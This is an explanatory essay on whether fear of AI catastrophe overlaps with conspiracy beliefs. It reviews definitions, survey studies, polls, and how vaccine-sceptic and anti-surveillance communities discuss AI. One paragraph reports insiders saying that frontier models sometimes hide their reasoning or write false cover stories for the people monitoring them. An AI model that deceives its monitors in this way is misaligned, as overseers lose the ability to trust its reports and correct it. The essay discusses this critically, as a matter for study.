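# AI catastrophe concern and conspiracy movements

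## What counts as a conspiracy theory about AI?

AI catastrophe concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower very many people through accidents, misuse or loss of control. Misuse includes cases such as a terrorist making a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended and nobody can correct them or switch them off in time. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed loss of control, cyberattacks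 and bioterrorism among the risks and called for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities.

Other researchers think the alarm is overblown. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes it as part of a moral panic, meaning public outrage far out of proportion to the actual harm. Alongside the scientists' warnings, there are also stories that governments, corporations or a hidden elite are building AI to control or kill people. Someone who says "AI is going to destroy us" could be referring to either the warnings or these stories. How much the two overlap depends heavily on how "conspiracy theory" is defined. A loose definition counts every worried computer scientist as a conspiracy theorist, while a very strict one leaves out stories that plainly belong.

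### Definitions

Psychologists mostly use the definition in *Conspiracy Theories* (van Prooijen and van Vugt, 2018), which describes a conspiracy theory as the belief that a group of actors has secretly agreed to pursue a malevolent goal. Such a theory asserts five things: a pattern (the events are connected), agency (somebody meant them to happen), a coalition (several people acted together), a threat (the aim is harmful or deceptive) and secrecy. This excludes a lone gunman, who has no coalition, and a surprise party, which poses no threat. Van Prooijen and van Vugt also require the conspirators to be human, which separates conspiracy theories from belief in ghosts or vengeful gods. They acknowledge that real conspiracies happen. Watergate was one, and so was the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated to study the disease.

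*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) divides AI conspiracy theories into two types. In one, powerful humans use AI for malicious ends such as tracking citizens. In the other, AI itself may eventually control humanity. The 2018 definition would exclude the second type because it involves no human coalition, although van Prooijen co-wrote both papers. The second type also closely resembles public warnings by Hinton and Amodei, but the survey's wording goes further than those warnings. One item, "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity", attributes a present purpose to the machines. Among 300 respondents, agreement with the two types correlated at 0.78, and the researchers merged them into a single scale. That is reasonable as a description of how people answer questionnaires, but it doesn't show that the two claims are the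 same kind of claim. The difference matters for any survey that measures how conspiracy-minded worried people are.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether conspiracy theories are suspect as a class. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) looked for a criterion that would identify the bad ones in advance and concluded that none exists. The theories people usually dismiss contradict an official account, attribute wicked motives, connect events that seem unrelated, and rely on what he calls errant data, details that the official account leaves unexplained. But true accounts of Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair had all of these features too. Keeley also rejected the common complaint that conspiracy theories are unfalsifiable, because someone investigating Richard Nixon, unlike a physicist studying particles, could not assume that the subject wasn't trying to mislead them.

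In Keeley's account, a conspiracy theory that goes wrong does so over time. His main example is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Some people held that the federal firearms and explosives agency had known of the plot and covered up its failure to stop it. The FBI then investigated and reported no such cover-up, so believers had to add the FBI to the conspiracy. When journalists also found nothing, believers had to add them too. With each addition, more people must keep quiet for the theory to be true, and believers must distrust more of the institutions through which people learn about public events.

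Taylor and Buenting (2010), in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*, named the two camps generalists and particularists. Generalists hold that one can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without looking at particular cases. Particularists, including Taylor and Buenting, deny this. Some philosophers suspect that the dispute is mostly verbal. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, point out that either side can win by choosing its definition. If a conspiracy theory is any explanation that cites a conspiracy, then some are obviously true and particularism follows. Generalism follows if the term covers only unfounded explanations of that sort. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that the current dispute is verbal but revive a version they consider substantial. Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should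 Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, reply that the choice of definition is itself open to argument, because anyone who wants to find out what, if anything, is wrong with these beliefs cannot start by assuming that something is.

The positions have moved closer together in recent years. Dentith's particularist *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) allows limited suspicion of a theory that has persisted for years without gaining evidence, repeats an old discredited story, is fantastical, or describes a secret somebody should have leaked by now. These features justify giving a theory low priority, but Dentith insists that they do not show it to be false. Noordhof's *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories* (2025) argues that they should count for more. It holds that some types of conspiracy theory are wrong to believe by default, such as those that contradict an official account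 with solid support from the relevant experts, and that evidence for them must first overcome this presumption.

For claims about AI, the remaining disagreement matters less than it might seem, because on either view someone still has to examine the evidence. A workable definition of a conspiracy theory is a claim that a powerful group secretly plots harm, held without adequate evidence. The plot and the harm come from the psychologists, while the clause about evidence follows ordinary usage. That clause makes the label a judgement about a claim at a given time, which new evidence can overturn, and particularists should welcome this. In 1999, Keeley's sample theories included the claim that the US National Security Agency monitored and recorded all transatlantic communications. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 did not prove that the surveillance covered all communications, but they provided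 enough evidence for the core of the claim that it no longer fits the definition. Each claim also has to be judged separately, since a person who is wrong about vaccines may be right about data centres.

### Three questions

Under this definition, a claim about AI is a conspiracy theory only if it meets three conditions. It must depend on a secret plot, so that it would fail if everyone involved were acting openly. It must depend on malign intent, with harm as the aim and not a side effect or a risk that somebody is taking. And it must lack supporting evidence. A claim that meets only the third condition is a mistake or a speculation, which may still be bad but calls for a different kind of answer.

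The claim that AI could escape human control does not require anyone to conspire. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the outcome depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. In that account, disaster could happen even if everyone meant well. Luccioni and LaCroix consider the danger inflated, but whether or not they are right, their disagreement with Amodei is an ordinary one about risk.

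Researchers inside the leading companies told Axios that their most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If models can do that, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and the argument for concern begins to resemble the conspiracy theorist's habit of treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Keeley asks his readers to imagine neutrinos that actively try to avoid detection. The resemblance is limited, because testers can build situations in which they already know the right answer, compare what a model writes with what it does, and let others repeat the work. Such tests can support or weaken the claim without anyone having to conclude that the testers are part of a conspiracy.

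A second claim, that AI companies hold stronger models than they release, does involve concealment, but it is well supported. In November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. These sources are anonymous, but theirs is not the only evidence. The companies had already shown some of the models at work, so the secrecy is only partial. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The claim also lacks the malign intent of a conspiracy theory. The sources said the models were held back for safety. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety,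 but that is an accusation about priorities, not about a plan to hurt people.

The episode supports Keeley's remark that large organisations leak. The people who work in them have ordinary consciences and grudges, and a reporter learned this secret from two dozen such people.

A third claim, that AI is a plan to depopulate the world, depends entirely on a plot to kill people deliberately, which counts heavily against it. The plot would need the cooperation of competing companies, rival governments and many thousands of engineers, some of whom already talk to journalists about much smaller matters. Nobody has produced a document or a defector to support it. The claim also repeats an older story about vaccines, and Dentith thinks this kind of repetition is one of the features that justify suspicion. Both the depopulation claim and AI catastrophe concern involve very many people dying, so a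 listener who attends only to that outcome will confuse them. They differ in the cause of the deaths, and so in what would prevent them. Safety testing and a regulator are sensible responses to the risk of an accident, but they would be useless against a plot that included the regulator.

Many real claims fall between these three. One item that Zhao and colleagues used is the claim that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly, violating their privacy. Much AI surveillance is publicly documented, and how much of the claim is true depends on how strictly one reads "constantly". People who agree with it may be drawing on news reports as much as on suspicion.

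The same questions apply to claims about people who warn of catastrophe. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the heads of AI companies cultivate alarm because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and therefore valuable. As an account of incentives, this does not depend on a secret agreement, since both the warnings and the money are public. It is harder to defend as a claim about what the leaders intend, because a warning can be sincere even if it benefits the person who gives it. The employees who voiced the same fears to Mills did so anonymously and had no product to advertise. A stronger claim, that the leaders have privately agreed to invent a danger they know to be unreal, would need evidence of that agreement. Accusations that safety groups run a hidden campaign have to meet the same standard.

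*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) applies the label to the whole idea of artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people in every area. It calls the idea "a dream, unmoored from reality". This use of the label is an analogy that falls outside the definition, because people who share an expectation, even if it is mistaken, are not plotting anything. The quoted description has also become less plausible in a year when an AI helped to settle the best-known open problem in mathematics.

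### The precedent of 5G

A single technology can attract reasonable and baseless claims at the same time, as 5G mobile networks did. As countries began to build the networks, governments asked whether equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei would expose them to spying or sabotage, and in July 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove that equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Residents raised the usual planning objections about the location of masts. During the same months, a rumour spread that 5G caused or carried COVID-19, and people in Britain set fire to masts.

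The three questions separate these cases fairly well. The planning objections involve no plot. The security question about Huawei involves a possible secret act by a hostile state, but it concerns a weakness in equipment that engineers can inspect, and the case for caution does not require that any sabotage has taken place. The simplest form of the virus rumour is just false, since radio waves cannot carry or create a virus. It becomes a conspiracy theory when somebody adds that the authorities know and are hiding it. That addition makes the rumour hard to correct, because believers then expect the authorities to deny it. The rumour did not discredit the security question or gain any support from it.

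RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) treats the attacks on the masts as a precedent. The commentary, by the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung, first ran in *USA Today* that June, a few weeks after the statement on extinction. Yeung predicted that AI would attract conspiracy theories because the systems cannot explain their own outputs, which leaves people to make up explanations, because their fluent, simplified answers discourage critical thinking, and because they come from large technology companies and government agencies that many people already distrust. He expected hostile states to exploit this, much as Russia had claimed that mpox was an American bioweapon, and he thought that violence was "practically to be expected".

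Part of the forecast has come true. By 2025, Zhao and colleagues could write that AI conspiracy theories were easy to find on social media. The evidence on violence is less clear. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, but they do not trace either attack to a conspiracy theory, and hostility to AI has many other sources. Yeung's commentary also contains a small confusion that has persisted. It closes with a joke that AI might one day become self-aware and take matters into its own hands, "proving all the conspiracy believers correct". But an AI that escaped its makers' control would vindicate the people who had warned of an accident and undercut the claim that the makers were in control all along.

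### Three kinds of overlap

Critics who say that AI catastrophe concern overlaps with conspiracy movements may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Organisations overlap when a safety group and a group that spreads conspiracy theories share staff, money, a platform or a campaign. Open letters, event programmes and funding records can establish this. The groups may be allied only because they have a common opponent, and the alliance does not show what the members of either group believe.

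Claims overlap when the same statement circulates both among people concerned about AI catastrophe and in conspiracy movements. AI safety researchers often say that "the companies cannot be trusted to police themselves," and the same sentence would fit equally well in a video about a global elite. The researchers usually go on to propose outside inspection, while the people in the video may conclude that the inspectors are part of the scheme. Counting shared phrases will therefore exaggerate the overlap, and anyone measuring it has to read or listen to what people say next.

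The two groups overlap in membership when the same person holds both kinds of belief, such as fearing a loss of control over AI and thinking that vaccines contain tracking chips. This can be common without any organised contact, and rare even where organisations cooperate closely. Establishing this overlap requires a survey that asks the same respondents about AI and about conspiracy theories unrelated to AI.

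## Are people who fear AI catastrophe more prone to conspiracy beliefs?

People who score high on questionnaires about conspiracy theories tend to like AI less and fear it more. The link ranges from weak to moderate, and part of it comes from how researchers worded their questions. The main studies measured related attitudes, such as dislike of AI, fear of AI in general, and agreement with conspiracy theories about AI, but did not compare belief in an AI catastrophe with belief in conspiracy theories on other subjects.

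### Conspiracy mentality and dislike of AI

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, tested whether personality predicts attitudes to AI. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 298 after dropping those who rushed or failed attention checks. Each person completed a twelve-item scale of attitudes to AI, several personality questionnaires and a five-item measure of conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. One of the five statements is that many important things happen which the public never hears about.

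People with a stronger conspiracy mentality tended to view AI less favourably. The correlation was −0.22, which means the two scores shared about 5% of their variation. After the researchers allowed for age, gender and the other personality traits, conspiracy mentality still accounted for 4% of the variation in attitudes, but this is of little use for guessing a particular person's view of AI. Agreeable people, who tend to be warm and trusting, viewed AI more favourably, and agreeableness predicted attitudes slightly better than conspiracy mentality did. Stein and colleagues think trust explains both results. Few people can inspect an AI system themselves, so their opinion of it depends partly on their opinion of the companies behind it.

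The attitude scale includes statements such as "I am afraid of AI" and "AI has more disadvantages than advantages", and others about whether respondents would choose a technology with AI over one without. It has no item on catastrophe, so the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction would presumably score as very favourable to AI, and someone who hates chatbots but finds talk of extinction absurd as hostile. Stein and colleagues wanted a general measure that researchers in different fields could share, and say that objections to AI are "not necessarily unjustified".

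Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *Attitude Towards AI*, came a little closer to answering this question by measuring fear of AI separately from acceptance of it. They surveyed 281 people each in the UK and the Arab world. People who believed more in conspiracy theories feared AI more, as did people who felt that outside forces ran their lives and people who thought that AI systems rarely explain their decisions. Sampling two quite different populations is a strength of the study. But a survey taken at one point in time cannot show that conspiracy beliefs cause the fear, and "fear of AI" includes fear of losing a job as well as fear of human extinction.

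### Conspiracy theories about AI itself

Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, developed the Artificial Intelligence Conspiracy Beliefs Scale to ask directly about conspiracy theories involving AI. In May and June 2024 they advertised an online survey in Turkey on forums, Facebook and WhatsApp, and 788 volunteers completed it. The volunteers' average age was 25, and about half were undergraduates. The final scale has 30 statements on five subjects: global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, the arms race, and personal relationships. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

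Scores correlated at 0.51 with a short general measure of conspiracy belief, which includes the claim that somebody is hiding evidence of alien contact. The two scores therefore share about 26% of their variation (0.51 squared). This correlation is fairly strong for psychology and much stronger than the one Stein and colleagues found. It is also roughly what one would expect, since both questionnaires are supposed to measure belief in conspiracy theories.

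Zhao and colleagues surveyed 300 Americans and then ran three experiments. In the survey, people who saw AI as more autonomous agreed more with AI conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.32), and people who thought its interests matched those of humans agreed less (−0.19). How intelligent people thought AI was made no significant difference. The experiments varied how autonomous AI seemed and whose interests it served. Participants read about an invented app, either a shopping assistant or a banking chatbot. Some read that it worked without the user's input, and others that it needed that input. Some were also told that it served users' interests, and others that it served the company's. Everyone then rated their agreement with conspiracy theories about the app, such as the claim that governments or corporations used it to gather personal information to control society. The table gives average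 agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Needs user's input | Works alone | Serves users | Serves company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US (400 people) | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking chatbot, US (400 people) | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, US and China (797 people) | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both features raised agreement every time, though in the last experiment, whose interests the app served had a far smaller effect on American participants than on Chinese ones. All of these averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant still leaned towards disagreement. Some of the increase may also be sensible, since someone who has just read that an app puts its developer's interests ahead of the user's has more reason to suspect it of misusing data.

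AI safety researchers also warn about autonomy and misaligned interests, so their warnings might unintentionally make conspiracy theories more attractive. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Their participants read about shopping and banking, not extinction, and the experiments presented the dangers of autonomy mainly as dangers to privacy. But they think a sense of threat explains much of the effect they found. In their first survey, people who worried that "something bad is going to happen to society" because of AI also agreed more with AI conspiracy theories (r = 0.63).

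If that is right, fear of AI may come first and lead people to look for someone to blame, whereas critics tend to suppose that a conspiratorial turn of mind causes the fear. Experiments on other subjects give this some support. *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs* (2025) includes an experiment with 278 people that used threatening information about genetically modified food, and another with 296 people about Japan's release of nuclear waste water. The threats increased belief in plots by other groups, apparently by making people more likely to see intention and pattern where there might be none.

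There is also some evidence of influence the other way, from conspiracy theories to views of AI. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges*, a doctoral thesis Zhao completed in June 2026, describes four experiments with 2,201 people in which some participants read conspiracy theories about AI. The first found no significant effect, but in the later ones the readers came to see AI as more like a person. They also used more personal pronouns when they talked to an AI system afterwards. People who credit machines with motives may find it easier to imagine them turning on humans, but the experiments measured only how human AI seemed.

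### What the scales count as a conspiracy belief

These findings depend on the questionnaires measuring what their names suggest, and the Turkish scale has a serious problem in this respect. Lin and colleagues write that conspiracy theories usually rest on belief in a secret and harmful plan. Yet the 49 items from which they built the scale included "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". That is a forecast and involves no plan, so anyone who signed the 2023 statement on extinction could agree with it. Another item, that only a handful of humans will be the power behind a world order controlled by AI, is closer to a conspiracy theory, but a person could also agree with it because of an ordinary worry about monopoly.

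Researchers who count fear of a machine takeover as a conspiracy belief learn nothing about people with that fear by finding that they score high on conspiracy belief. The scale is only partly circular in this way, because it also includes claims about hidden control, but a respondent can score high without accepting any of those claims. Someone who strongly rejected all eight statements on global control and strongly agreed with the other 22, which concern disinformation, jobs, the arms race and relationships, would score 3.93 out of 5, compared with a sample average of about 3.66.

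The results suggest that the scale measures a good deal of ordinary worry. Its scores correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI replacing workers (0.65) than with general conspiracy belief (0.51). Respondents also agreed least with the statements on global control, which sound most like a conspiracy theory. Those statements averaged around 3.4, compared with around 4 for the statements on the arms race and on relationships.

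The results for education point in the same direction, though less firmly. More educated people usually believe less in conspiracy theories, but on the Turkish scale graduates scored higher than people who had finished only high school (3.75 against 3.51). Graduates may have read more about AI and picked up more of the concerns that experts discuss. But the high-school group had only 92 people, and the difference was not statistically significant on the global control statements or on a five-item short version of the scale. The sample was also young and made up of volunteers, so the result supports only tentative conclusions.

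No scale of AI conspiracy beliefs existed, so Lin and colleagues collected statements from conspiracy theories on social networks and from earlier research on people's concerns about AI, and seven language and measurement experts reviewed the list. They also hold that fears about jobs, weapons and the destruction of humanity have already turned into conspiracy theories, which makes it natural to include those fears. They expected AI conspiracy beliefs and AI anxiety to go together, so they took the correlation between the two as evidence that the scale works. But some correlation was likely from the start, because one of the studies they drew on for statements had produced the anxiety questionnaire they later used as a check. Researchers would also need to measure fear and conspiracy belief separately to observe whether one turns into the other.

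Zhao and colleagues made a different choice with a similar effect when they merged the statements blaming humans with those blaming AI itself, for statistical reasons. An analysis of the answers pointed to a single underlying factor, and every statement was reasonably well related to it. A one-factor model fitted the data well on two of three indicators but poorly on the third, with a value of 0.135. Lin and colleagues, who used the same indicator, wanted it below 0.08.

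Because the scale is merged, its correlation of 0.63 with worry about society also cannot show whether the worried people suspect governments, fear AI, or both. Zhao and colleagues did not measure general conspiracy mentality in any of their studies, and they acknowledge that this prevented them from validating the scale further. Their data therefore cannot show whether people who accept conspiracy theories about AI also accept them about vaccines or the moon landings.

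Some people also tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. If all the statements on two scales run in the same direction, this habit alone will produce a correlation. The example statements given by Lin and Zhao and their colleagues all run one way. Stein and colleagues guarded against the problem by making half of their statements favourable to AI and half unfavourable, and they found by far the weakest link. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the difference in their results this explains.

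### How many worried people are conspiracy believers?

Even if conspiracy believers are much more likely to fear AI, most people who fear AI may not be conspiracy believers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 believe strongly in conspiracy theories, and 150 of those fear AI. Half of the other 800 also fear it, so 400 of the 550 people who fear AI are not strong conspiracy believers.

| | Fear AI | Do not fear AI | Total |
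|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conspiracy believers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

In this invented population, three quarters of the believers fear AI, compared with half of everyone else. But of the 550 people who fear AI, only 150, or 27%, are believers. The correlation between the two beliefs is 0.20, about the size that Stein and colleagues found. Even if all 200 believers feared AI, they would be only a third of those who did. Believers are outnumbered because the other group is four times as large and fear is common there too.

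How well the example matches the real world depends on how common each belief is. *Conspiratorial thinking in a 50-state survey of American adults* (Perlis, Uslu and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online survey of 123,781 people. After weighting, 19% agreed with all four conspiratorial ideas in the survey, which is close to the example's 200 in 1,000, but 78.6% agreed with at least one. By that looser standard, most people who worry about AI would be conspiracy believers, as would most people who don't.

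Fear of AI is also common, and it is too widespread among both liberals and conservatives to be confined to a conspiratorial fringe. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of Americans in a nationally representative poll from April 2025 said AI will threaten the future of humanity, including 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. By September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports concern among 61% of liberals but only 44% of conservatives.

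If 19% of adults are strong conspiracy believers and 73% are concerned about human survival, then believers make up at most 26% of the concerned, even if every believer is concerned. With the 56% from the 2025 poll, the maximum is 34%. These percentages are rough because they combine surveys with different samples, but errors of a few points would not make believers a majority of the concerned.

The maximum possible share of strong conspiracy believers is much higher among people who hold a stricter belief. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Strong conspiracy believers, who are 19% of the general population, could in principle make up as much as 70% of this group, but nobody knows whether the true share is near 70% or near 19%.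 The people who expect extinction also don't behave like a movement so far. Only 6% of voters in the same poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The answers also depend on what people have in mind when a pollster mentions a threat to humanity. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. A respondent who chose humans might have been thinking of a terrorist with a biological weapon, a hostile government or a secret elite, and only the last would be a conspiracy theory. Polls like these can show that concern is far too common for conspiracy believers to account for most of it, but not how many worried people have a plot in mind.

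### A study that would separate the two beliefs

*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that measured belief in catastrophe directly. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 US residents about "p(doom)", the informal term for the probability that AI causes extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Most disagreed that they worried about AI taking over the world. Lonelier and more neurotic people were more pessimistic, and more agreeable people were more optimistic, which fits what Stein and colleagues found. The researchers also measured self-esteem and social competence, and could have tested the overlap with conspiracy beliefs by adding five questions about them.

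A better study would ask separately about accidental AI catastrophes and deliberate plots. Some statements would describe a catastrophe that nobody wants, for example that AI systems could escape their makers' control despite the makers' efforts to prevent it. Others would say that a powerful group is secretly developing AI to harm or subjugate people. The same respondents would also answer questions about conspiracy theories unrelated to AI. Half the statements in each set should be worded so that agreeing means rejecting the belief. This would keep a habit of agreeing from creating a correlation.

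Researchers have already made this kind of distinction on a related subject. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a questionnaire on the end of the world that distinguishes people who think human actions will bring it about from people who expect God to. Those who blamed human actions took present-day global threats very seriously. Researchers could similarly ask people who fear an AI catastrophe who or what would cause the deaths, and whether independent inspection of AI companies would make them less likely. People who fear an accident and people who believe in a plot should disagree on the second question.

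If belief in a plot were closely tied to unrelated conspiracy theories but belief in an accident were only weakly tied to them, the correlations found so far would mostly reflect questionnaires that mixed the two beliefs. If both beliefs were closely tied to unrelated conspiracy theories, critics would have much better evidence that AI catastrophe concern and conspiracy belief attract the same people. The researchers would then need to check whether distrust of companies and governments explains the connection, since distrust could lead someone to both beliefs without either causing the other. Surveying a random sample of the population instead of volunteers from a website would also let them estimate what share of worried people believe conspiracy theories.

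An experiment could test whether a warning about an AI accident pushes its readers towards believing in a plot. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a safety researcher's warning about losing control of AI, a story about a secret plot, or something unrelated. They would then measure concern about AI catastrophe and belief in conspiracies, immediately and again some weeks later.

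## How do anti-vaccine, anti-surveillance and anti-elite communities talk about AI?

Vaccine sceptics, opponents of surveillance and people who believe in a secret elite all talk about AI in their newsletters, websites and podcasts. Most examples are about vaccines, tracking, electricity bills or the religious beliefs of billionaires, rather than AI catastrophe. Nobody seems to have counted what share of any of these communities' AI talk is about catastrophe, so the evidence is limited to examples.

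The closest content analyses did not focus on AI. *Delegitimizing the Legitimate* covers 270,806 posts in 21 Telegram channels linked to the Canadian far right. Its topics include technology, COVID-19 and the "New World Order", a supposed plot to set up a single world government, but AI has no category of its own. *New world order, globalism and QAnon communities on Brazilian Telegram* (2024) covers 5.5 million posts from 217 communities, but its data end in August 2024, before the events described below.

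The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) tracked posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. When these posts raised wider worries about AI, they were mostly about jobs, the environment, or privacy and surveillance, and the report does not list catastrophe among these main worries. However, a search for posts about data centres would miss much of what people write about extinction, and the posts came from the general public, not only from conspiracy movements.

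### Vaccines and the launch of Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after returning to office, President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX to build data centres and other AI infrastructure. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, quoted Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison as saying at the White House event that after sequencing the genes of a patient's tumour, one could design an mRNA vaccine for that patient and make it robotically in about 48 hours. Such vaccines treat people who already have cancer by teaching the immune system to destroy tumour cells, according to POZ, a magazine about HIV.

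Many vaccine sceptics already believed that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were dangerous and that the authorities had hidden the harm. Some also believed that these vaccines cause unusually aggressive tumours, known as "turbo cancer". Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, says there is no credible evidence for this. People who believed in turbo cancer would have thought that the cancer treatment Ellison was offering could itself cause the disease.

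The cardiologist Peter McCullough, a prominent critic of the COVID-19 vaccines, responded within a day. By 22 January, his *Oracle Chairman Pushes AI-Generated Cancer mRNA Injections Developed in 48 Hours* (2025) was among the trending vaccine-related posts on Substack, a newsletter platform. In a second post on 23 January, *Larry Ellison Sells Stargate AI-Driven Personalized mRNA Cancer Vaccines*, McCullough saw promise in using AI to combine patient records and read scans, but rejected the 48-hour claim because Moderna was still running trials of its own mRNA cancer vaccine. This is an ordinary objection, since making a vaccine quickly does not show that it works.

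The oncologist Vinay Prasad also objected on medical grounds, and neither his argument nor the other doctor's depends on a conspiracy. In *Artificial intelligence and mRNA vaccines are not going to cure cancer*, he expected AI to have many uses in health care but was less enthusiastic about mRNA vaccines, citing their side effects.

Other writers tied Stargate to older suspicions about vaccines and surveillance. In *Say NO to the AI-Powered Biotech Takeover of Medicine*, Simone Gold, a doctor who had campaigned against COVID-19 vaccines, warned of an "unholy alliance between Big Tech and Big Pharma" (Gold, 2025). Gold described Stargate as a personalised mRNA cancer vaccine, but it was a plan to build data centres, and the vaccine was one possible use of them. Western Standard's *MAGA nation pushes back on digital ID, mRNA vaccines* similarly overstated the plan by calling digital medical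 IDs and custom vaccines two of the venture's top priorities. The WinePress's *Trump To Usher In The "Golden Age Of Vaccines" With Project Stargate* claimed that Oracle would track vaccine recipients with "precision accuracy".

Within days, a remark about a possible cancer treatment had led writers to claim that the treatment was the purpose of the whole project, and then that it was part of a system for monitoring people. The first claim is a factual error, and the second is closer to a conspiracy theory because it gives the project a hidden use. In all of these reactions AI is only a tool, and the feared harm comes from the vaccine or from whoever holds the records. The writers would have had much the same complaint if Ellison had credited another technology with designing the vaccine.

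### Health sites and the MAHA letter

By 2026 the health sites were writing about data centres. Natural News has published false claims about vaccines for years, but its article *The AI data center revolt* (2026) concerns land, water, electricity and the small number of permanent jobs at each data centre. Much of it could have appeared in a local newspaper. The same page links to a video titled "Investing in Big Tech AI Infrastructure is Investing In Your Own EXTERMINATION". "Extermination" normally means deliberate killing, so the title suggests a plot rather than an accident.

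Health Impact News (2026), another site that opposes vaccines, presented people who object to data centres as "ordinary, average Americans" worried about their homes, their families and a future with Big Tech in control. It also called AI a bubble that is still inflating. People who expect AI to collapse as an investment have less reason to fear that it will overpower humanity, though some may hold both views.

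In August 2026, nearly 200 activists from "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), the movement around Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that includes many vaccine sceptics, wrote to Trump to object to a 2025 executive order that promoted coal power for AI data centres. They asked the administration to consider solar and geothermal energy instead (Swenson, 2026, *MAHA activists urge Trump against promoting coal*). The signers included Zen Honeycutt, who founded the group Moms Across America, and Charles Eisenstein, a former speechwriter for Kennedy.

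The letter cites the well-documented hazards of soot, mercury and the heavy metals in coal ash, and does not allege a plot. It also accepts that American leadership in AI is important. *MAHA warns Trump against coal-powered AI data centers* (Geman, 2026) reports that the signers wanted farmers, doctors and MAHA leaders to help write "health-first standards for AI infrastructure". Honeycutt told Geman that data centres were a new interest for many in the movement, and connected them to its older aim of keeping toxins away from families. The White House replied that greenhouse gas emissions had fallen during Trump's first term and that voters had given him a mandate to undo climate policies.

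The signers do not speak for all of MAHA. Honeycutt asked MAHA Action, a political committee aligned with Kennedy, to sign and got no reply. MAHA has spread false claims about vaccines, but the signers' claim about coal smoke is sound.

### Cameras, glasses and digital identity

Opponents of surveillance are a looser group, ranging from civil-liberties lawyers to people who expect a world government. They all believe that governments and companies watch people without their consent, and some of the evidence is strong. Most of the public shares their unease. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) asked Americans how AI would affect 13 areas of life. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one.

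Cameras sold by the company Flock and AI glasses sold by Meta became targets of hostility in 2026. Flock's cameras photograph the licence plates of passing cars, creating records that police can search. Meta's glasses have a built-in camera and an AI assistant, and critics call them "pervert glasses". In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, the technology journalist Merchant (2026) treats the hostility to both products, and to data centres, as one mass opposition to big technology companies. Merchant describes a case in which a grand jury refused to indict a man whom a camera had recorded destroying Flock equipment.

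People can object to these devices without believing a conspiracy theory. In normal use, a plate reader records drivers who are not suspected of anything, and a person wearing camera glasses can film strangers without their consent. A critic may also predict that police or employers will misuse the recordings. Right or wrong, that prediction does not assume that anybody installed the cameras for a secret purpose.

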